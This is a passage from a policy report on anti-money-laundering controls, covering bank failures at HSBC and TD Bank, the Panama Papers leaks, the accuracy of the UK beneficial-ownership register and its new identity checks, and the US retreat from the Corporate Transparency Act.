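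HSBC says it has always met its legal duties to report, and three reports in five months is more than the usual schedule requires. Detection worked quite well here. An internet search raised the right suspicion when only about $6 million of the eventual $30 million or more had moved. But the people who had the suspicion were in the United States, and the account was in Hong Kong. Alexis Grullon, who monitored international payments for HSBC in New York at the time, told reporters that foreign branches usually ignored his questions about who owned an account. He recalled wondering why the bank was filing suspicious activity reports when the account was still open.

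Even the American court order didn't stop the money from leaving. Eleven days after the order, HSBC Hong Kong refused a subpoena for WCM's records on the ground that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. So the last $7 million escaped partly because of a gap between legal systems, which a more diligent compliance department in New York could not have closed. Closing the accounts in October might not have ended the fraud either, because WCM also used other banks. WCM's founder, Ming Xu, denies that it was a Ponzi scheme. He later started a new version of WCM in China, where a court convicted him of related financial crimes. According to the Chinese court documents, that venture also had an account at HSBC.

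### Two sellers of companies

The Panama Papers, published in April 2016, were based on 11.5 million documents leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. OCCRP's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Fresh Financial Secrets* (2018) describes a second leak of 1.2 million documents. This second leak is more useful for learning what the firm knew about its clients, because it covers the months when the firm was trying to find out more about them.

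ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* reports that two months after Mossack Fonseca discovered its data breach, it couldn't identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75% of its 10,500 in Panama. Just before the first stories appeared, the firm had told ICIJ that its due diligence often exceeded the required standard.

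The firm argued that its clients were the bankers, lawyers and accountants who ordered the companies, not the people who ended up owning them, and that it always knew what the law required it to know. This defence had some merit in the British Virgin Islands. EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers* notes that the law there at the time allowed company providers to rely on such intermediaries to check the owners' identities, so an intermediary might have had the owner's name even if the firm did not. The defence was weaker in the Seychelles, where one of the firm's own directors wrote that relying on certain third parties "could be considered a breach" of the law, and where an official audit found that the firm had violated six laws and regulations.

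The scramble showed that some of the names really were in those filing cabinets. Aides to Petro Poroshenko, then president of Ukraine, sent in an electricity bill to prove his identity, and Jackie Chan supplied a passport scan to keep his film companies open. But a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the firm's companies wrote in March 2017 that one client had disappeared. Internal emails also describe a suggestion that an accountant in Uruguay handwrite and backdate an ownership document. He refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would easily detect the forgery. If he had agreed, the firm would have had a complete file to show an inspector.

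Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018, but many of its customers moved their companies to other providers in places such as Guernsey and Cyprus.

Mossack Fonseca often had no name to check, but Formations House, a London company seller, served clients whose records a proper check would have turned up. OCCRP's *What Is a Company Formation Agent?* (2021), which draws on a leak of the firm's files, describes one such client, a man whom India had sanctioned for market manipulation and Dubai had fined for lying to regulators. The firm also registered a British company for the daughter of a Sicilian mafia boss and set up shell companies that posed as Gambian banks. OCCRP doesn't give the total number of clients, so these cases can't show how common such customers were. But they are a reason to doubt that collecting owners' names would do much by itself in a trade where, OCCRP says, simple registrations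 cost as little as £9.99.

### TD Bank's guilty plea

A leaked report doesn't prove wrongdoing, but TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, admitted the main facts of its case in court in October 2024. It became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Justice Department announcement in IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It agreed to a fine of $1.43 billion and the forfeiture of $452 million. FinCEN added a penalty of $1.3 billion, its largest ever against a bank, and four years under an independent monitor. The penalties totaled more than $3 billion, and regulators also capped the bank's assets.

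Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Most of this was probably harmless, because it included nearly all domestic electronic transfers, such as wages and household bills, and most cheques. The three laundering networks in the case moved $670 million, about 0.004% of that $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored total is therefore a poor guide to how much criminal money TD handled.

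One of those networks hardly needed the gap. It brought more than $470 million to the bank, largely in cash over the counter, and gave employees gift cards worth about $57,000 to keep the deposits going, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 deposited. Da Ying Sze, who pleaded guilty to laundering drug money, often carried the cash into branches in bags. In 2020 an internal report listed a clothing company connected with him among the bank's largest cash customers, and an analyst flagged it. The executive in charge of compliance responded only by asking for the report every quarter instead of every month, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD neither admits nor denies the parts of that order that go beyond its plea agreements.

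The order is the best available account of what happens between a bank suspecting a customer and closing the account. TD had no process for restricting customers it had reported. Investigators considered closing an account only after a certain number of reports, and until about the summer of 2019 a single employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. When the bank began to clear its backlog of unread alerts, it found more customers it wanted to drop, so the queue for closures grew. From 2018 to 2021 customers in that queue received more than $5 billion, an average of over $250,000 per account, which implies roughly 20,000 accounts. One of these customers was a brokerage based in Ecuador and registered to a Miami home. Staff asked to close its account in October 2018, after it had moved more than $200 million in suspicious payments. It kept operating without restrictions until July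 2019, while the bank continued to file reports about it.

Prosecutors and FinCEN both blame TD's limits on compliance spending. Executives held the compliance budget level under what they called a "flat cost paradigm", and compliance managers listed working within it among their accomplishments. TD added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to late 2022. FinCEN had already penalised the bank in 2013 over a Ponzi scheme run by a Florida lawyer, Scott Rothstein. It found that the bank's software had flagged his accounts but employees had failed to recognise the suspicious activity. During a later Ponzi scheme, TD began reporting suspicious payments only after a police inquiry in 2021. Those reports covered about 1% of the payments, and TD reported almost all the rest in 2024.

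TD was probably much worse than most large banks. FinCEN says that TD knowingly spent about a tenth as much on these controls as its peers, and the bank nearly doubled its compliance staff in six months once investigators were involved, so at least some of the failure was fixable. But HSBC, another large bank, also admitted serious failures in 2012. According to The Regulatory Review, the Treasury's 2026 risk assessment discusses two recent enforcement actions against banks with inadequate controls, though one of them may be TD's own case. There may be fewer enforcement actions in future, because FinCEN's proposal of April 2026 would reserve them for serious or systemic failures and require regulators to consult FinCEN before acting. TD's failures would presumably still qualify, but taking nine months to close one reported account might not.

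### Accounts that police want open

Sometimes a suspicious account stays open because investigators have asked the bank to keep it open so they can watch it. FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) tells banks that complying may help a case, though the decision remains theirs. Since 2021, the law reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) has required each request to include an end date and the requesting agency to send FinCEN a copy within two business days. Guidance published by the American credit union regulator, NCUA (2021), says the bank must also keep monitoring the account and reporting on it.

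A reader of a leaked report may be unable to tell whether the bank had received a request like this. The police may have been watching some of the customers in the FinCEN Files, and a few of the banks that look careless may have been doing what the police asked. Such requests are a poor explanation for the two best-documented cases. TD's own staff had asked for the closures, and the accounts stayed open because of a queue. At HSBC, WCM emptied its accounts in the week after an American agency went to court to freeze them.

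The leaks provide well-documented examples of some of the world's largest banks continuing to serve customers they suspected, and several of these banks had already paid large penalties and promised to improve. The examples show that a customer doesn't necessarily lose access once the bank becomes suspicious, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. That would require drawing a random sample from FinCEN's millions of reports and tracing what happened to each account, including how much money left before it closed. The examples also suggest that better detection of accounts run by AI agents would achieve little if it only produced more reports. Somebody would need the power to freeze an account on suspicion, and an innocent customer would need a quick way to get it back.

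## The accuracy of the UK ownership register

Mossack Fonseca couldn't name the owners of most of its companies, and police who wanted the names it did have needed to know which firm to ask. A public ownership register should solve both problems, because companies have to declare their owners in advance and anyone can look them up. The United Kingdom began publishing one in June 2016. *The end of anonymous ownership* (Palmer, 2017), written for the campaign group Global Witness, calls it the world's first open-data register of companies' real owners. Outsiders can download the whole database and search it for mistakes, and several have done so. Most companies name somebody, but nobody knows how often that person is the real owner.

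### What companies must declare

British law calls a beneficial owner a *person with significant control*. The term covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or controls it in another way. If another British company holds the controlling stake, that company can appear in the entry instead of a person, and readers then have to look up who controls it. Companies must report their own controllers and confirm the details at least once a year (Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy, 2021, *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*).

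The public can see a controlling owner's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and contact address. Shareholdings appear only in bands of 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and 75% or more. A few owners can keep their names off the register for their own safety. Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?*, an early look at the data, counted about 30 who had been granted this right.

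Most entries are simple. According to Global Witness, two years after the register's launch, 87% of companies, or almost 3.6 million, had filed at least one owner, and the average company had 1.13 owners.

Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, at first asked for no proof of any of this. The law made companies responsible for reporting, and the agency had neither the powers nor the resources to question what they filed, as Global Witness complained in *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* (2019). The register listed "Jesus Christ" and "Darth Vader" as directors, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

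### Four kinds of error

Suppose the city official's consultancy is a British company that she owns outright. If it files nothing about its owner, or claims to have none, the information is *missing*. If it declares that it owns itself, the entry is *malformed*, meaning it can't be right as written. If it names a nominee as its owner, the entry is complete and well formed but *false*. An entry can also be *true but uninformative* if it satisfies the law without identifying any person.

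Each of these problems takes different work to find. Software can detect malformed entries from the register alone. Finding a missing owner requires another source that shows who should be listed. Exposing a nominee usually requires investigating the company itself. Enforcement won't remove the uninformative entries, because the companies that filed them have done nothing wrong.

### A lawful chain with nobody at the end

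Suppose instead that the official goes into business with four acquaintances. Together they own a company in a country that doesn't publish shareholders' names. She holds 24% of it, and the others hold 19% each. The foreign company owns all of Quay Ltd, a British company. Quay owns all of Harbour Ltd, which signs the contracts and sends the invoices.

Harbour correctly names Quay as its controller. No individual has more than 25% of Quay, so if nobody controls it in some other way, Quay can lawfully declare that it has no person with significant control. Quay generally shouldn't name its foreign parent instead, because most foreign companies aren't eligible. Global Witness lists naming an ineligible company among the common ways of avoiding disclosure. A police officer who looks up Harbour will find Quay, then look up Quay and find a statement that it has no controlling owner. Yet the official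 is the largest owner of the business and is entitled to $72,000 of every $300,000 in profit.

Now suppose that the four acquaintances secretly hold their shares on her behalf and do as she tells them. The law then requires Quay to name her, so its statement is false, even though the wording is the same. To tell the two situations apart, police would have to learn what she had agreed with the other four, and would probably need help from the foreign country. If there were no secret agreement, a threshold of 10% would put all five names on the register. But any threshold would leave out people with smaller holdings and would not reveal a private agreement.

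The length of the chain wouldn't make her look suspicious, because ordinary corporate groups have much longer ones. Polovnikov and colleagues traced 1,007 British subsidiaries of companies with securities traded in the United States. Only 39% belonged directly to the ultimate parent. For 21%, at least three other companies sat between the subsidiary and the parent, and the longest chain had 11.

### What the audits found

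Global Witness and four other organizations, with 30 volunteer data scientists, carried out the first audit in November 2016, within months of the register's launch. They analysed the first 1.3 million companies to file, according to Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* (2017). Global Witness examined the full register in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 results in the table come from Global Witness' *Revealed UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* and from a summary in Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019). The 2019 percentages are based on an assumed total of about 4.1 million companies, inferred from the 2018 figures. The last row comes from Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026).

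| What the check found | Source and date of data | Number | Share | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declares no owner | Global Witness, 2019 | 336,224 | 8% of companies | Missing, or true but uninformative |
| Company names a foreign company as ultimate owner | Tax Research UK, 2019 | 8,872 | 0.2% of companies | Missing |
| Company appears to control itself through a circle | Tax Research UK, 2019 | 487 | 0.01% of companies | Malformed |
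| Owner controls more than 100 companies | Global Witness, 2019 | 6,711 | 0.2% of companies | Possibly false |
| Declared shareholdings add up to far too much | Polovnikov and colleagues, 2021 | 25,160 | 0.6% of companies | Malformed |
| Known parent can't be traced from its subsidiary | Polovnikov and colleagues, 2021 | 355 | 26% of links tested | Missing |
| Incorporation document used personal data without consent | Companies House, to March 2026 | 77,900 | equal to 1.4% of the register | False |

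The percentages can't be added to give an overall error rate, because some companies appear in more than one row and the largest group may contain mostly lawful declarations like Quay's. Malformed entries are rare, even on a generous count. Polovnikov and colleagues took the midpoint of each shareholding band and flagged any company whose total exceeded 150%. The highest total was 2,562.5%. Some of the flagged entries may still be correct, because British law treats each joint holder of a block of shares as holding the whole block.

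The 26% figure deserves more attention than the others because it rests on evidence from outside the register. Companies with securities traded in the United States must give American regulators a list of their subsidiaries. Polovnikov and colleagues took 1,362 links from these lists, between 304 parents and 1,328 active British subsidiaries, and looked for each one in the August 2021 register. For 355 of the links, or 26%, they found no path from the subsidiary to the parent. Part of the shortfall comes from their method, which matched companies by name and could miss a foreign parent whose name was spelled slightly differently. The groups had already published these links in America, so they had little reason to hide them in Britain. If even a fraction of the gaps are real, many owners are missing from the register even when companies are honest and have good lawyers.

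The same study shows that software could identify more ultimate parents if filings were better. When the necessary links had been filed, the study's program ranked the correct ultimate parent first in 96% of cases, however long the chain. Across all 1,362 original links, the figure was only about 71%, because some filings were missing.

Suspicious patterns are weaker evidence than this. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* found one individual recorded as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to an agent that sells *shelf companies*, which are dormant companies registered in advance for resale. The agent may actually own each company until it is sold, in which case the entry becomes false only if nobody updates it after the sale. Global Witness (2018) also found 345 companies whose owner was a disqualified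 director, but someone barred from running a company can still own shares in one. Another 7,848 companies shared an owner, an officer or a postcode with a company suspected of money laundering. A shared postcode is weak evidence because thousands of companies can be registered at a single formation agent's office.

These checks don't flag a nominee who acts for only one company and has a valid name and address. So the audits reveal a good deal about careless filing but very little about competent lying. The government doesn't have a figure for such false declarations either. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that it tracks accuracy by counting up-to-date filings, verified identities, and companies whose records it has corrected or removed (Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2026) reproduces the answer). None of these measures tests whether a declared owner is the real owner,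 though she said more were in development.

### Identity checks since November 2025

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 now requires Companies House to promote accuracy and to keep its records from giving the public a misleading impression. Since March 2024, Companies House has been able to question filings, reject them and remove false information.

Identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a 12-month transition for people already on the register. Directors and controlling owners can verify online for free through the government's One Login service, using photo identification such as a passport. They can also use an authorised provider, such as an accountant, who must be based in the UK and have an anti-money-laundering supervisor. Each person gets a code and has to attach it to every role they hold. A new company can't register until its directors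 have verified, but its controlling owners have another 14 days. Existing directors had to verify by the time their company's next annual confirmation statement was due.

The most recent count is from 11 November 2026, six days before the transition ended. It appears in ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), and Companies House published rounded figures a week later in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement, and 11.4%, or roughly 600,000, were on what the agency calls a compliance or enforcement pathway. People had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 85.55% of those due, leaving about 2 million overdue. An appointment is a role, so a person who directs three companies counts three times.

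The 88.1% is limited evidence about owners, because the confirmation statement covers the verification of directors. Controlling owners have separate deadlines, and the 85.55% combines them with directors. Owners probably have a lower verification rate than directors. In August 2026 Companies House singled them out as a problem, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body. One innocent reason is that people who are both director and owner often forget to enter their code a second time.

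Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption group, used a freedom of information request to find out how many people had missed their deadlines earlier in the year. Companies House sent businesses 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, and 183,000 controlling owners were in default in May. The official progress report supports the number of letters, since it counts more than 750,000 by 31 March. The number of owners comes only from the information request. Spotlight on Corruption points out that 983,000 is almost a fifth of the number of companies on the register. But a letter shows only that someone missed a deadline, and many recipients have probably verified since.

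The penalties so far have been small. Courts had convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file confirmation statements where an unverified identity made the offence worse, and fined them a total of £32,745, or about £250 each. The first three convictions for identity offences came in September 2026. One director was fined £166 for a late filing and for verifying about nine months late, having signed company accounts before then, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*. By early November, no action against a controlling owner had been publicised, according to *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) by the law firm Brodies. If an owner fails to verify, only the owner is liable, not the company or its directors. A fine of a few hundred pounds is a minor expense for somebody hiding $300,000, although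 persistent offenders can also be disqualified as directors.

### A real person in a false role

Verification establishes that the person applying exists and is who she claims to be. Whether she owns the company depends on who paid for the shares, who receives the profits and whose instructions the directors follow, and One Login checks none of these. The ownership entry is therefore still the company's own statement, even though the name in it has been verified.

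The check should therefore work well against invented and stolen identities, which were a serious problem. The 77,900 incorporation documents in the table all used somebody's personal data without permission. The check does much less against nominees, who are real people and have agreed to take part. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, which the agency came across in March 2026. Someone had targeted people in a community in Northern Ireland on social media, paid them for their personal details and used the details to set up fraudulent companies. The agency responded by flagging every application from the area for extra checks. Selling your details is easier than sitting through an identity check for a stranger, so verification might have put some of these people off, but presumably not all.

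It does even less about Harbour and Quay. Their directors can verify their identities on time, and both companies will then count towards the 88.1%. Quay has declared that it has no controlling owner, so the official never has to prove her identity.

An AI agent has no passport, so to get a British company it would need at least one human director willing to verify their identity. This is a real obstacle, and a stronger one than the register posed when it accepted an entry under the name Darth Vader. But once the agent found such a person, the company's entry would look like any other small business's.

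Some of the checking also depends on company sellers, the trade that did so badly in the experiments. By the end of March 2026, authorised providers had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total. Companies House had already suspended 74 providers and ended the registration of 56, and it lists complicity by providers among the common forms of abuse. Others don't have to verify yet, and Spotlight on Corruption found no timetable for companies that act as directors, limited partnerships or the officers of companies that are controlling owners. The remaining reforms will run well into 2028, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *UK Government updates ECCTA implementation timeline*.

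Companies House could also examine the ownership of every new company, though this would be expensive. Britain registered 815,280 new companies in the year to March 2026, and spending an hour on each would take about 500 full-time staff. But an hour's check wouldn't expose a nominee whose paperwork was in order. It would make more sense to spend days on each of the few thousand riskiest companies, if the agency could identify them.

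### What the register is good for

The best argument for the register is that investigators use it despite its errors. In October 2025, Companies House helped the National Crime Agency find suspect businesses for Operation Machinize 2, a campaign against laundering through barbers, vape shops and mini marts. Police and other agencies visited 2,734 premises, arrested 924 people and seized more than £10.7 million. The agency's intelligence also contributed to a case against three firms that had helped overseas clients, mostly based in China, register more than 11,000 British companies. The firms had made no anti-money-laundering checks, and the High Court closed all three.

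These results come from company data in general, including addresses and directors, and it is unclear how much the ownership entries added. Referrals also lead to few investigations. In the year to March 2026, Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which can shut companies down, and these referrals led to 19 investigations.

A false entry can still be useful to police. If the official's company names a nominee, police have somebody to question, and since November 2025 that person should have a verified identity and be easier to find. Filing false information is an offence, so prosecutors may be able to punish the nominee even if they can't prove the bribe. If the official used an anonymous company in a country with no register, police would have no named person to question and prosecutors would have no false filing to charge.

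The new rules also seem to have changed what companies do. In the week before verification became compulsory, Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to controlling owners, 62% more than at the same time in 2024. Applications to close companies rose by 24% over the following months, to 139,000. Some owners were probably correcting old entries because they would soon have to verify them, and others closing companies they no longer wanted to be responsible for. But a company that replaced its real owner with a nominee would also have filed a change, and the totals don't show how many did so. The effect on ownership entries was also small at first, with about 5,900 extra changes that week in a register of 5.5 million companies.

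Companies House no longer accepts every filing it receives, and it now stops more suspicious ones before they reach the register. It blocked 9,556 applications to form companies in the year to March 2026, up from 2,302 the year before. Attempts may have increased too, so the rise doesn't show that a larger share of fraudulent applications now fails.

Much of the evidence that the register is inaccurate exists only because the data are public. Global Witness says it would never have found the suspicious entries otherwise, and Polovnikov and colleagues needed the complete database to test the links between parents and subsidiaries. A register that only officials could search might contain just as many errors, but nobody outside the government could count them. Publication also lets a bank, a journalist or a business partner notice that a company's declared owner doesn't match the person they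 have been dealing with, which Companies House can't do from its own files.

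## The US Corporate Transparency Act and the retreat from ownership reporting

Britain has spent ten years trying to make its ownership register more accurate. The United States began collecting the same kind of information in 2024, stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies fourteen months later, and now plans to delete most of what it received. The American register failed because the government withdrew it, whether or not anyone had learned to file false information undetected.

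A control's *durability*, meaning how long it stays in force, is separate from how well it works during that time. Suppose a hypothetical register exposes half of the hidden owners whom police look up, and each year there is a 10% chance that the government abolishes it. The register has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten years, so an owner who hides today would have about a 17% chance of exposure if police looked her up in ten years.

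### What the Act required

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto of the bill. The Act covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state office, along with foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Each had to report its beneficial owners to FinCEN. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it, according to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings*.

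Companies had to attach an image of each owner's identity document. Those created from January 2024 also had to name the *company applicant*, the person who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. Police could often have used that name to work out which company provider to ask for a copy of the city official's passport.

The Act exempted 23 kinds of organization, including certain investment funds and inactive companies with no foreign owner. The Treasury could exempt others if it found that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security then agreed in writing.

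Most of the American companies that still had to report were small businesses, which made the Act easy to attack. But a law against shell companies could hardly avoid covering small businesses, because shell companies also look small on paper.

Only authorised recipients could ever see the register, under strict protocols set by FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023). FinCEN expected law enforcement agencies and financial institutions to benefit from it. Closed access protected owners' privacy but ruled out audits like those in Britain. If the deletion goes ahead, outsiders will probably never learn how accurate the reports were.

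### Fourteen months of reporting

FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to report. By November 2024 it had received roughly 6.5 million reports, 20% of that number, according to the lawyer David Lopez-Kurtz in *Shall Be Maintained*. Older companies had until 1 January 2025 to file, and many evidently waited. American companies eventually filed about 15 million reports, the Treasury told CBS News for *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Some may have filed more than once, so this suggests that at most 46% of the expected companies complied.

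Lawsuits interrupted the final rush. On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. An appeals court restored it on 23 December, and another panel of the same court blocked it again on 26 December, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an article for truck owner-operators. The Supreme Court lifted that block in January 2025, but a second Texas order remained in force until 18 February. FinCEN then moved the deadline to 21 March. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or American companies.

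American companies formed before 2024 never faced an enforced deadline, so their owners could ignore the law without risking a penalty. Companies formed in early 2024 did face one, because they had only 90 days to report. Waiting makes more sense the more people expect a rule to disappear, and an AI agent with no urgent need for a company could also wait before forming one.

The Treasury's announcement came a day after Elon Musk, who was then leading the government's cost-cutting drive, told a comedian on X that he could "look into" the Act. Democrats are suspicious of the timing, but it doesn't prove that Musk caused the decision. President Trump had already ordered agencies in January to reduce the cost of regulation.

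Later in March, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) put the policy into an interim rule. The rule used the Treasury's power to add exemptions to create a 24th, which covered every company created in the United States.

### What the final rule leaves

FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that took effect three days later. It made the interim exemptions permanent and removed a few remaining duties, such as naming American company applicants. Its main effect was to make the exemptions harder to undo. The extra savings were only about $233,000 in the first year, according to *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

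Under the original rule, a company had to name its owners in all four of the situations below, unless one of the 23 exemptions applied, but it now has to name them in only one.

| Owner | Company formed in the United States | Company formed abroad and registered in a US state |
|---|---|---|
| US person | No report | Company's own details only |
| Foreign person | No report | Company's details and the owner's |

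FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 companies still have to report, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). That is 0.09% of the original 32.6 million. The share that has to name an owner is even smaller, because a foreign company owned entirely by US persons does not have to name anyone. The interim rule gives 20,000 foreign companies as 0.6% of the original total, but this is a misprint for 0.06%.

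FinCEN kept foreign companies in the reporting system because it considers them riskier. It cites an FATF study in which most cases involving shell companies included one from a foreign jurisdiction. But the FATF draws on cases from many countries, and a Delaware company would count as foreign in any case outside the United States. The rule also depends on where a company was formed, so a corrupt foreign official can avoid it by owning an American company. In their lawsuit against the rule, 20 states and the District of Columbia make a similar point about foreign firms that set up American subsidiaries. American firms that sell shell companies also did especially badly in the email experiments.

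The Treasury says banks will reduce the risk because they must still identify a corporate customer's owners when it opens an account. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't cover companies that have no account with an American financial institution. Ownership records are also harder to find in bank files than in a central database, so investigators may have to subpoena one bank after another to learn who owns a company.

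The duty on banks may change too. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the information they already hold or their own risk procedures require a check, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The Act requires FinCEN to revise the underlying rule, and the government aims to publish a proposal in March 2027, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026). It is therefore risky to rely on the banks' duty as a permanent substitute for the register.

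### Deleting the reports

FinCEN plans to remove the data on US persons in a single operation. It will identify these people by documents such as passports and driver's licences, and it won't tell individual companies when it has finished. The operation won't cover information about US persons in filings made after 10 February 2027, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

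A future Treasury could restore the reporting duty by issuing another rule, but it couldn't recover deleted reports, so companies would have to redo much of the work they had done to comply. FinCEN estimated that companies had already incurred about 40% of the first year's expected costs, which comes to roughly $9 billion.

Lopez-Kurtz argues that the deletion is illegal. Under the Act, FinCEN "shall" keep the required information for at least five years after a company ceases to exist. He writes that the power to exempt companies covers their duty to report, not FinCEN's duty to keep what it has. The Treasury might be able to rely on a broader exemption power in banking law, but he found that the final rule doesn't invoke that power for the deletion or mention the five-year duty. FinCEN instead cites privacy, information security and public trust. Those are respectable reasons for deleting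 data about people who no longer have to provide it, but they don't release FinCEN from its duty under the Act.

### Costs, privacy and usefulness

FinCEN estimated that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year, and says the exemptions save about $9 billion a year on average. Both totals are based on an estimate that a company with simple ownership needs 90 minutes and about $82 to report, while one with a complex structure needs almost 11 hours and up to $2,593.

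Reports from all 32.6 million companies would have cost only $2.7 billion at $82 each. The other $19 billion of the estimate comes from assuming that many companies have more complicated ownership. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since most British companies declared a single owner. But the comparison is imperfect, because a company with one owner can still be held through a long chain of other companies.

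The register might have been worthwhile even at $9 billion a year. If we use Pol's figure of $364 billion for American criminal proceeds and again count a dollar of harm for each dollar of proceeds, it would have had to prevent about 2.5% of that crime to cover its costs. That is possible, but a lot to expect from a database that a criminal could defeat by naming a nominee as the owner.

In the interim rule, FinCEN concedes that it had not done the quantitative work needed to value the information and that its earlier estimates were "partially speculative". In 2022 the Treasury called the lack of timely ownership data a key weakness in American controls, but by 2025 it had concluded that reports from American companies would not be "highly useful". The new administration weighed costs differently, and the interim rule offers little new evidence about usefulness.

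Supporters of the register have no measurement of its value either. It was supposed to help by having an owner's name on file before anyone suspected the company, but the system ended before many investigations could have benefited. Two county prosecutors, Mary Moriarty in Minnesota and Laura Conover in Arizona, make the best case for it. They want to use the reports against wage theft, fraud and cartel money laundering. They correctly point out in their complaint that investigators "cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", but for the same reason a useful register has to collect information about millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

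Apart from the paperwork, a small-business owner may reasonably object to having her identity documents in a federal database that police can search, even if the public can't. In *Major Win for Main Street*, NFIB, a small-business lobby, calls for the government to destroy the existing data as well as end the duty to report. Banks might have used the register to check what customers told them, but they did not unite to defend it. According to ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association asked for some of the exemptions in the final rule.

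A register meant to find companies run by AI agents would face the same objections. Almost every company that filed would be ordinary, so the burden of filing would be obvious immediately and would fall mostly on people with no connection to the problem. Unless the register produced some early successes, legislators would struggle to defend it to constituents who complained.

### Courts, Congress and the states

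In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Act itself, ruling that it falls within Congress's power to regulate commerce and does not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Opponents have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and their petition was pending in August 2026. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general support a review because they believe the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

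Two lawsuits challenge the exemptions. The 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on 27 October 2026, and the two prosecutors sued in Washington in November. The states claim that the Treasury exceeded its authority, failed to justify its reversal and announced the deletion without inviting public comment, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. It is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

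The main legal question is how far an exemption can go. The Treasury can point out that the Act lets it exempt "any entity or class of entities", and American companies are a class. The states reply that Congress can't have meant to let the Treasury remove more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covered. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (Weissinger and McClanahan, 2026) explains that, under a recent Supreme Court decision, judges must settle this themselves and need not defer to the Treasury's reading. The states seem to have the better argument about what Congress wanted, but the Act's broad wording makes the outcome hard to predict.

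Courts can also weaken controls. In March 2026 a Texas judge threw out a separate federal rule on reporting certain home purchases, according to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*.

Congress could settle the matter by changing the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 26 to 25 for a bill that would write the exemption for American companies into law and order FinCEN to delete their data within 90 days. If the bill became law, a new administration could no longer restore reporting on its own. Opinion does not divide entirely by party, since Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who co-sponsored an earlier version of the Act, has criticised the exemptions.

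State laws have provided little backup. Only New York has its own ownership reporting law, which covers limited liability companies, but its scope depends on the federal definitions. FinCEN's exemption of American companies therefore put the New York law in doubt too. State legislators passed amendments to end this dependence, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed them in December 2025, according to Windels Marx's *NY LLC Transparency Act* (2025). As a result, New York has since January 2026 required reports only from limited liability companies formed outside the United States.

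### Europe's narrower retreat

The European Union also retreated, but it kept its registers. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened member states' ownership registers to the general public. The court found that public access was "seriously interfering with the fundamental rights to respect for private life" and to data protection, in a passage quoted by Indicator, a publication for online investigators. Several governments then closed their registers to the public.

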